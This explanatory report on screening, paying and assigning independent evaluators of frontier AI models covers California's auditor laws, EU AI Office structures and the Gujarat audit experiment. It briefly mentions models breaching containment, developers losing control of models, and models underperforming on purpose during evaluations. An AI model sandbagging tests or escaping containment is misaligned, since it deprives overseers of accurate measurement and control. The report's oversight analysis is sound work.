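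AB 1405 requires less evidence of skill but applies to more auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to list their certifications and file a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Auditors can redact trade secrets, which may include the details another evaluator would need to compare methods.

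| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Designation as an IVO | Entry in a public registry |
| Who needs it | Nobody, but auditors can apply | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
| Evidence of competence | Qualifications and proposed methods, which the agency judges | A description of procedures and any certifications |
| Payment | Market rates, regardless of the result | Reasonable compensation |
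| Ways to lose the status | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to be written | Removal for violations, after notice and a chance to respond |
| Deadline | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |

AB 1405 also sets rules for how registered auditors behave. They can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. Former employees of the company who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit have to wait 12 months after leaving before auditing it. Each report must disclose gaps in the auditor's evidence and access, but the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the company.

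Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules. That avoids duplication, and accountants have long experience with independence and documentation. But they aren't necessarily good at testing models. Their professional code requires general competence but doesn't specify what a competent test of a frontier model involves.

Both laws have a significant limitation for frontier AI because they define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack may not count as a covered audit unless the test is part of checking the company's compliance. AB 1405 may therefore do little to screen the evaluators whose results are hardest to compare.

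SB 813 also doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Under an early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a model had official certification when it caused an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Dropping this provision gave developers less reason to use the scheme, but also less reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

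### The governor's expert group

Newsom also appointed four experts to advise on AI oversight. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) identifies them as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that their task included advising whether developers should have to embed evaluators and whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate audit.

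The state released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), they call for independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and for baseline safety standards for all AI developers. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

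If the legislature acts quickly, California could require independent tests before it has decided who is qualified to run them. The criteria for IVOs aren't due until 2028, and the registry isn't due until 2029. Lawmakers could avoid this by bringing those dates forward or giving evaluators temporary approval under simpler criteria.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both September laws because they would create a Californian auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the laws. The Alliance is right that early rules may later conflict with others, but SB 813 reduces that risk by requiring the agency to draw on existing standards and revise its criteria regularly. Waiting for international agreement could also leave the field without any screening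 for years.

### Scoring, registration, certification and accreditation

Regulators can screen evaluators in four main ways, which differ in how much the field has to agree on beforehand.

| Method | What happens | What it needs | What it tells a developer or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A regulator rates an organisation against several criteria | Clear criteria, evidence and consistent scorers | How strong the organisation looks on each criterion |
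| Registration | An organisation gives its details to a public body and accepts rules of conduct | A legal duty to register, a way to complain and the power to remove members | Who the evaluator is and which rules it must follow |
| Certification of individuals | A professional body checks a person's knowledge and conduct | An agreed set of skills, an assessment and a disciplinary process | That the person has met a professional standard |
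| Accreditation of organisations | An authorised body checks that an organisation can competently carry out a stated kind of test | An agreed method or performance standard, expert assessors and repeated checks | That results from this kind of test deserve confidence |

Registration needs the least agreement, because a public body can run a registry without knowing what a good cyber evaluation looks like. The body mainly records information and responds to complaints, so registration is weak evidence of skill. AB 1405 requires the registry to state prominently that a listing is not an endorsement, but an auditor must still put its registration number on every advertisement.

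Scoring requires more judgement because officials have to decide how much weight to give a published benchmark or a year of red teaming, and they may disagree. The AI Office could test for this by having several people score the same evaluator separately before it relies on the results. A score can reflect partial evidence, which suits a young field, but it needs frequent updates because an organisation may lose half its experts in a month when the whole profession has only a few hundred people.

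Medicine and accounting certify individual practitioners. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, discussed doing the same for AI auditors in an older report on accountability. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, recommended that certified auditors be liable for "false assurance of compliance". Such liability would discourage careless approval, but it might also deter people from entering the profession.

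Certification needs a test that candidates can pass or fail. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that to recognise individuals as experts, "we do have to have something to assess them against". A certificate in statistics, research ethics or secure handling of data would be feasible now, because those subjects are well established. A certificate in eliciting a model's most dangerous abilities would go out of date quickly. It would also be weak evidence of a team's ability, since a good evaluation combines several people's skills. AB 1405 allows for this by requiring the people on an audit to have the necessary expertise collectively.

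### Why accreditation needs an agreed method

Accreditation is the hardest of the four to introduce early, but the most useful for comparing results because it concerns an organisation's ability to carry out a particular test.

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water follows a published method, and an accreditor can test it by giving it a sample with a known amount of lead and checking whether its answer is close enough. An accreditor can't do this for a test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks, because nobody knows the right answer in advance and evaluators don't agree on the tasks, the budget or what counts as success. If evaluator A applied for accreditation, the accreditor could confirm that A follows its own protocol carefully, but couldn't tell whether A's result of 44 was better than B's 57.

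Practitioners who spoke to Fathom want accreditation but describe a field that isn't ready for it. Shea Brown, who heads the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation before anything else, because clients can't tell which firms can do the work. But Brown also says there are no hard standards for what counts as sufficient testing. Chowdhury says she has to help every client define a good result. These firms mostly assess products that businesses use, such as an AI agent that handles insurance claims, but frontier evaluators face the same difficulty, probably in a worse form because their tests change so quickly. Fathom has an interest in the subject as the sponsor of SB 813.

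SB 813 tested, on a small scale, whether a government can recognise expert evaluators before it has standards for their work. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the version of the bill that reached an Assembly committee in July. That version would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. IVOs would then have checked whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other use of AI.

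The final law kept the recognition of experts but dropped the commission that would have written the standards they apply. Instead, the agency will identify existing standards with the help of working groups, and each IVO will propose its own methods. This fits the argument that a regulator can screen organisations before it can accredit them for a particular test. The evidence is limited, because trade associations opposed the bill and lawmakers may have cut the commission for political reasons.

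Illinois avoids the problem because SB 315 requires only compliance audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for checking a company's records and internal controls, so an accreditor could probably assess today whether an organisation can do this work.

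An authorised body could still accredit evaluators for secure storage, record-keeping and independence before a common test exists, since it can check these without one. It would have to state clearly what the accreditation covers. Otherwise a developer could present accreditation for data security as proof that the evaluator's results are correct.

A national licence could combine these steps. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill in June under which CAISI would license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. Anthropic has also proposed that the government publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. A mandatory licence would have more effect than California's voluntary designation, but mistakes in the criteria would also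 do more damage, because a good evaluator without a licence couldn't do the work.

### Strict rules and a small pool

The main objection to screening is that it could make a shortage of evaluators worse. Suppose ten organisations can test for a certain risk and each can do three evaluations a year, for a total of 30, while developers need 25. If new rules disqualify four of the ten, capacity falls to 18, and seven models go without an external evaluation. Their developers might then qualify for the Code's exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator.

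Independence rules could exclude even more organisations than rules on skill. The AI Evaluator Forum says an embedded evaluation organisation should not be owned or governed by a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. These conditions are reasonable, but commercial firms may fail the second because they sell several services to the same company. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present.

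*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), published by the think tank interface, makes the opposite case. Written before the Code was final, it argues that the Code should require external assessments by default and exempt a developer only if a four-week search finds no qualified assessor. New organisations would then be confident enough of demand to enter the market. The AI Office would accredit a network of evaluators and check their competence, independence and integrity, so that developers would feel safer sharing confidential information with them. Governments would support the market with grants and competitions and expand their own testing capacity.

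The final Code has a similar exemption, but its other exemption, for similarly safe models, reduces the guaranteed demand.

Soder and Oueslati argue persuasively for clear rules, but their argument doesn't justify strict ones. An investor or a university group is more likely to start an evaluation organisation if it knows that developers need evaluators and what evidence it would have to provide. A requirement for five years' experience of testing frontier models would be clear but would keep almost every newcomer out. The effect of clear rules is also difficult to separate from that of demand. Commercial firms such as Booz Allen have entered the field while the AI Office's criteria are still provisional, which suggests that paying clients are enough to attract some organisations.

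Official criteria could also help capable but unknown newcomers, who might find it easier to pass a fair assessment than to build a reputation without clients. Brown says clients struggle to tell which firms are legitimate, and Fathom reports that large companies tend to call one of a few recognised names. Smaller developers would benefit too because, as Soder and Oueslati point out, they rely more on outside expertise than large companies do.

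A regulator could therefore be strict about conditions that any new organisation can meet, such as refusing payment that depends on results, disclosing its owners and protecting confidential data. For skill, the regulator could accept several kinds of evidence, including a trial evaluation of a model that anyone can download. It could then give newcomers provisional approval for one type of risk and have them work alongside an experienced team on their first frontier evaluation. This would take some of the experienced team's time, so it would add capacity only after a delay.

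Published scores would also make the Code's exemption harder to abuse. At present, a developer that wants to avoid external evaluation can reject an unfamiliar applicant as unqualified, and the AI Office has to argue about the applicant's merits afterwards. If the applicant already had an adequate score for the relevant risk, the developer would have to explain the rejection.

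## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An approved list limits which evaluators a developer can hire, but the developer still picks one from the list, usually pays it and decides how much it can see. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier companies therefore largely control what evaluators test, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

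### How selection and payment affect methods

Developers that prefer quick, cheap evaluators encourage other evaluators to offer smaller budgets and simpler scaffolds too. A flat fee can have the same effect if it has to cover computing costs, because every extra run reduces what the evaluator earns.

An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to return also has a reason to soften its report. In a CalMatters story carried by Lost Coast Outpost, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assemblymember who worked on both of the state's auditor laws, quotes evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This is second-hand testimony and she named nobody, but it is credible because METR acknowledged a similar pressure in its report on OpenAI.

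Credit ratings are the usual warning against letting companies choose and pay their evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues note that these agencies had a government designation, so official recognition didn't keep them strict. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a statistical comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

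Evaluators may also have other business with the developer. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls, for example, would be judging its own work if it later tested them. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

### The dispute over METR's ties

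METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but it still faces accusations of bias. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes.

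One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

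None of this shows that METR softened a finding. The reply about timing is a good answer for that investigation, but it doesn't settle whether the same person should investigate OpenAI again. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators step aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company, but that rule wouldn't cover a seat on a nonprofit's board. For former employees, a waiting period like the 12 months in California's AB 1405 seems reasonable, although every such rule shrinks a very small pool of evaluators.

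The complaint about effective altruism is harder to turn into a rule. An evaluator may be too hard on a developer because they believe AI is very dangerous, or too lenient because they want another contract. Kalkar and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to assess political and ideological conflicts.

### Direct contracts and donations

Regulators and developers can arrange payment and selection in at least five ways.

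| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The developer, and others if the contract allows |
| Philanthropic funding | Donors | The developer, by granting or refusing access | The developer, and others if the access terms allow |
| Pooled industry fund | Developers together | The fund | The developer and, in one proposal, an oversight body |
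| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The government, which tests the model itself or hires contractors | The government, which decides what to share |

The Trump administration has mostly let developers choose their own evaluators. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that leading AI companies agreed on 29 September to voluntary standards that include independent audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the agreement doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer's audit could therefore be much less rigorous than another's and still meet the standards. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably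 gain business from stricter rules.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes a market in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed verifiers compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. Competition could lower prices and encourage better methods. But if companies choose their verifiers, the verifiers may also compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. Licensing would prevent this only if the government checked the verifiers' work and withdrew licences from those that were too lenient.

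When donations fund an evaluator, the developer no longer pays it but still controls its access to the model. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that philanthropic money is unpredictable and can't support a field that needs to grow.

### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum could bring the first members together and provide the initial money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The nonprofit would set eligibility criteria and approve a list of evaluation methods that could change with the technology. It would also rotate assessors between companies and give them a protected way to report interference.

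Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund for assessments. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 that this would be between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies. A contribution of $10 million would pay for at least 16 assessments at the lowest assurance level, based on cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues. A shortage of qualified people would probably limit the number of assessments before a shortage of money did.

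The fund's main weakness is that a developer could stop paying and hire its own assessor if it didn't like the fund's choice. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that requires companies to pay in advance, with fees based on the amount and complexity of the work. A fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, while a separate oversight body would decide which ones were qualified. Neither developers nor evaluators would have any part in governing the fund. The findings would go to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court where necessary.

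Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and retesting models. Neither the companies that pay nor the original evaluator could veto this work. Without money for a second evaluation, a regulator that received a score of 44 from evaluator A would not learn that evaluator B might have reported 57. Another part would pay for shared methods, training and grants to new evaluators.

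Kalkar and colleagues use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, as one of their models because companies are legally required to fund it. Those fees pay for the board itself, and public companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The board is therefore a precedent for compulsory funding, but not for taking the choice of auditor away from companies. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

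Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside "skilled person". The regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator could use a similar power for disputed or high-risk cases without first setting up a fund to pay for every evaluation.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body that would assign developers an auditor for each audit. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee their firms. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system. The proposal is also meant to provide steady funding for new auditing firms.

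The Federation prefers this to testing by an independent federal agency, partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. It cites *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which is about the president's power to dismiss agency leaders. Private auditors could do the technical work while the government supervised them.

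That would only partly solve the problem, because the clearinghouse would be a federal body too. An administration that wanted to favour a company could try to influence which auditor the company got. Assigning auditors by lottery within each speciality, and publishing the assignments, would make this harder. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body outside government might be better protected from political changes and government salary limits.

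Because the fee is opt-in, companies confident of a good result would have the most reason to join, while those with something to hide could keep hiring their own auditors. A regulator could reduce this problem by making clearinghouse audits compulsory for certain models, or by giving less weight to audits that developers arrange themselves.

### Government testing

A government that tests models itself doesn't need to please a client, but it may still need developers' consent to access their models. According to the consultancy EY, the Trump administration announced on 5 May that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to test frontier models before release.

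Governments also have interests that could affect which risks they test and which findings they publish. They may want domestic companies to win a technological race, or want a model for their own armed forces. Private evaluators would be a useful check on governments, just as government tests are a check on evaluators that depend on developers.

### Who should write the tests

The organisation that designs a test doesn't have to be the one that runs it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, distinguish four ways of developing evaluations:

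- A government body leads the work.
- A government works with contractors.
- Third parties develop the evaluation with grants.
- The AI company develops it.

Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for choosing who should write an evaluation, and a two-step process for finding candidates who are both capable and suitable. Conflicts of interest count against AI companies, but outsiders may lack the necessary information or skill. For example, a test of nuclear weapons knowledge may need classified information, which favours a government. A company may know best how to test an unusual feature of its own model, though someone else should then check the test. They also recommend public tools, accreditation and help connecting third-party evaluators with AI companies.

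Separating design from testing would limit what a developer gains by choosing its evaluator. If a government or a grant-funded group had already fixed the tasks, minimum budget and scoring rules, a lenient evaluator would have fewer ways to produce a low score. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the line between developing and conducting an evaluation can blur. In agent tests, for instance, the tester often has to adapt the scaffold to the model.

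### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on assigning and paying evaluators centrally comes from audits of industrial pollution. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules required qualified teams, recertification every two years and a change of auditor after at most three years, but the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the results were unreliable.

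Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | Random |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced repeat measurements for a random 20% of readings |
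| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

The old fee was often too low to cover the cost of taking and analysing samples, so some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken. To check the ordinary audits' accuracy, the researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat measurements at a sample of plants in the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and many readings clustered just under it.

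Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the pollution readings they reported were 50 to 70% higher. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports in each. This is good evidence that incentives changed the auditors' behaviour, rather than that the new system attracted more honest firms. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

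Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They think the parts depend on each other. For example, an assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and checks would be less effective if plants could keep rehiring lenient auditors. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

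### From factories to AI models

The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, and the experiment suggests that qualifications and rotation rules aren't enough to overcome it. The checks are harder to copy in AI because they relied on auditors and checkers in Gujarat measuring the same pollutants at the same places with the same standard procedures. If a second AI evaluator reports a score of 57 where the first reported 44, nobody can tell from the scores whether the first was dishonest, careless or using a different protocol.

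A checker could instead repeat the first evaluator's protocol or read a sample of its transcripts. This would expose false reporting and mistakes, but not a protocol that was too weak. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be riskier because, without a known right answer, the bonus would reward them for agreeing with the checker, even where the checker was wrong.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms took part, and in both years more auditors wanted to join the new system than it needed. Frontier AI may have only two or three organisations that can test for a given risk, some of which will be busy or have a conflict of interest. Repeating evaluations to check them would also use scarce staff. If the field can do 30 evaluations a year and developers need 25, repeating one in five would use up the spare capacity.

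Random assignment could help even if every evaluator were honest. The table uses the earlier made-up model, which has a true score of 56, and three evaluators whose methods differ. It shows the probability that the reported score falls below the threshold of 50, making a dangerous model appear safe.

| | Standard deviation between evaluators of 8 points | Standard deviation of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
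| The developer picks the evaluator that gives the lowest score | 54% | 7% |
| An outside body picks at random | 23% | 2% |

The calculation assumes normally distributed differences, no chance error and a developer that knows exactly which evaluator will score its model lowest. Random assignment more than halves the risk in the first column, but common methods reduce it further, even if the developer still chooses the evaluator, because they leave less to gain from shopping around. Common methods wouldn't stop an evaluator from leaving a bad result out of its report. Independent payment and outside checks address that problem.

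### Badly designed schemes

Paying evaluators independently doesn't guarantee a useful assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

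An effective scheme therefore has to get both its scope and its incentives right. An industry fund that approves evaluation methods, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, could favour tests its members can easily pass. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, so that neither companies nor evaluators decide which risks deserve attention. They also criticise recent American laws and bills for concentrating on catastrophic risks from frontier models and paying too little attention to everyday harms from the products built on them.

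The concern about protecting companies applies most clearly to schemes that offer developers legal benefits, such as the one Fathom describes. If a favourable report made a developer harder to sue, a lenient verifier could leave injured people worse off than if nobody had assessed the model. California's lawmakers reduced this danger by dropping a benefit of this kind from SB 813.

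## Bringing evaluators and subject experts together

Paying evaluators independently makes them more likely to report what they find, but two honest evaluators may still look for different dangers. To share a method, they first have to agree on who might cause harm, how, and which steps a model could make easier. Much of the knowledge they need for this belongs to virologists, security researchers and other specialists who have never evaluated a model. The AI Office reaches these specialists through a loose network of evaluators, an official scientific panel and paid contracts.

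### The Network of Evaluators

The Network grew out of an online workshop on 13 December 2024. In its *Call for evaluators*, the European AI Office invited organisations and university research groups to submit abstracts of their published work on systemic risks, from biological weapons to disinformation. Submissions closed on 8 December, and invitations went out three days later, two days before the workshop. More than 70 organisations took part.

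The AI Office held a second workshop in Brussels on 28 April 2025. According to the European Commission's invitation, *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*, organisations could submit their evaluations for independent reviewers to judge against draft criteria before the meeting. Participants would then discuss whether the criteria worked. The invitation describes the Network as a mix of research institutions, businesses and public bodies.

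The European Commission counts anyone who agreed to join while taking part in either workshop as a member, so membership is not a qualification. Its known privileges are small. When the AI Office looked for participants for its July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications, members who specialised in the topic only had to mention their membership.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the Network might supply a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers for companies and the Commission to hire, which would have made it more official. The AI Office has since begun work on its scoring system for evaluators, which could serve the same purpose.

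The workshops have had two known results. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Commission told EU lawmakers the reviews from April would inform its rules on how it evaluates models. The workshops also led to an article in *Science*. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. Its 22 authors include staff of the AI Office, RAND, METR and Irregular, all writing in a personal capacity. The article offers criteria for choosing a test but no common protocol.

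### The scientific panel

The scientific panel has a firmer legal basis because the AI Act requires it. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise the AI Office on evaluation methods and on which models carry systemic risk, and they help develop benchmarks. They can also help national authorities, and individual members may carry out evaluations for the Commission.

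The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or when a model appears to meet the legal conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations meets those conditions. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part, and must set out the facts and reasons.

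According to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer for safeguards, none of which the panel can do on its own authority.

A minority of worried members can still seek evidence to persuade the rest. If a third of the members (20 of 60) agree, one of them can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, although the AI Office may refuse.

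The European Commission's call for candidates (2025) required panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models when they applied and throughout their term. Members publish a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone. No country can have more than three nationals on the panel, and at least 80% of members must come from the EU or the associated countries of the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association.

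The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every case of a model breaching containment and what the companies had changed as a result.

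Members met in person for the first time at that second regular meeting, on 23 November, and discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The panel is therefore still deciding which problems to work on, and common test methods will take some time to develop.

### Contracts for specialist testing

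The AI Office also pays for expertise. In spring 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender, as reported in MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of its six lots each cover one kind of risk: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth covers software and infrastructure for testing AI agents.

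The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, sets out similar work for each risk. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. It then builds tests that only the Commission can use, fits existing public tests into the same framework, and writes a reference procedure and a reporting template. The AI Office can also order red teaming or an uplift study as needed.

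FAR.AI leads the CBRN work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project with SecureBio and SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, won the work on sociotechnical risks.

Shared contractors may make governments' methods more similar without a formal agreement. SecureBio (2026) notes that it had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI, the American testing body. If it uses similar tasks for both clients, American and European results will be easier to compare, but any mistake in its account of the threat would affect both sets of results.

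The budgets are small. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety organisations to bid, lists the CBRN lot at €1.8 million. If the contract is worth that much, the six organisations would share about €600,000 a year. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would pay for one or two outside assessments at the lowest assurance level.

The reference procedures could do more than the private tests to make results comparable. The Commission has good reason to keep its tasks secret, since developers could otherwise train on them, but secrecy also prevents developers' own evaluators from using them. The Commission could safely publish most of a procedure, such as the minimum budget, the scoring rules and the way to report failed runs.

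### What subject experts know

Paskov and colleagues recommend involving subject experts in designing a test so that it closely reflects the real task. In biology, for example, an evaluator can establish that a model answers difficult questions correctly, but it takes a biologist to judge whether a lack of answers was ever the main obstacle. If people usually fail because they lack practical laboratory skills, a model could get a near-perfect score on a written test without adding much danger.

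Experts also know what was possible before the model existed, so they can recognize when a correct answer is weak evidence of added risk because anyone could find it in a textbook. They can judge which mistakes matter, since a professional might notice and correct an error that would stop an amateur. Uplift studies need a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one, and experts can suggest one.

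Experts in a threat don't necessarily understand AI. They may assume that a model will fail where people fail, or overlook a strange but effective approach that no person would try. Evaluators therefore need to show experts transcripts of what models did and revise the scenario based on their feedback, which a single workshop at the start of a project doesn't allow.

### From a threat to a choice of tests

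Mougan and colleagues work through a cybersecurity example in which someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. EU law requires the regulator to be proportionate when it decides which tests to demand. A test must provide useful information, be the least burdensome way to get it, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs the benefit.

They judge a test's usefulness by four criteria. It should be realistic, including the incomplete information and odd system settings a real attacker would face. It should be sensitive enough to detect an improvement, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails. It should also be specific to the scenario and rigorous in its measurement. Burden includes the money and time a test takes and how far it intrudes on the developer's business.

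| Test | What it involves | Relative cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model gets the relevant section of code, which contains planted flaws | Lowest | Screening: failure is informative, success is only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | The model works on a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to a professional's | Higher | Showing how far a model gets and where it fails |
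| CyberGym | The model faces a larger and more varied set of flaws, from discovery to exploitation | Apparently the highest | Giving more precise and realistic results |

A regulator might require the cheapest test by default and add the others if there are signs of higher risk. This makes sense for a weak model, because one that can't exploit a flaw after being shown where it is will rarely succeed without help. That reasoning fails if the evaluator used a poor scaffold or the model underperformed on purpose. Starting with the cheapest test is also of little use for the most capable models. OpenAI's agents have already broken into a real company, so a regulator would have reason to start with the more demanding tests.

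### From a threat to a threshold

The article doesn't set a threshold. A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows where a figure like the 50 in the earlier example might come from.

Suppose security experts estimate that 200 groups will each attempt a certain attack once a year with a model's help. The government decides it can tolerate at most 10 successes a year, so the highest acceptable success rate is 10 / 200, or 5%. Evaluators then run a study in which volunteers attempt a harmless simulation of the attack. Of the volunteers using a model that scores 40 on the cyber test, 3% succeed, compared with 7% of those using a model that scores 60. If the success rate rises in a straight line between those scores, a 5% rate corresponds to a score of 50.

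The result depends heavily on the experts' first estimate. The table assumes that the straight line continues beyond the two models in the study.

| Estimated number of groups | Acceptable success rate | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 75 |
| 200 | 5% | 50 |
| 400 | 2.5% | 37.5 |

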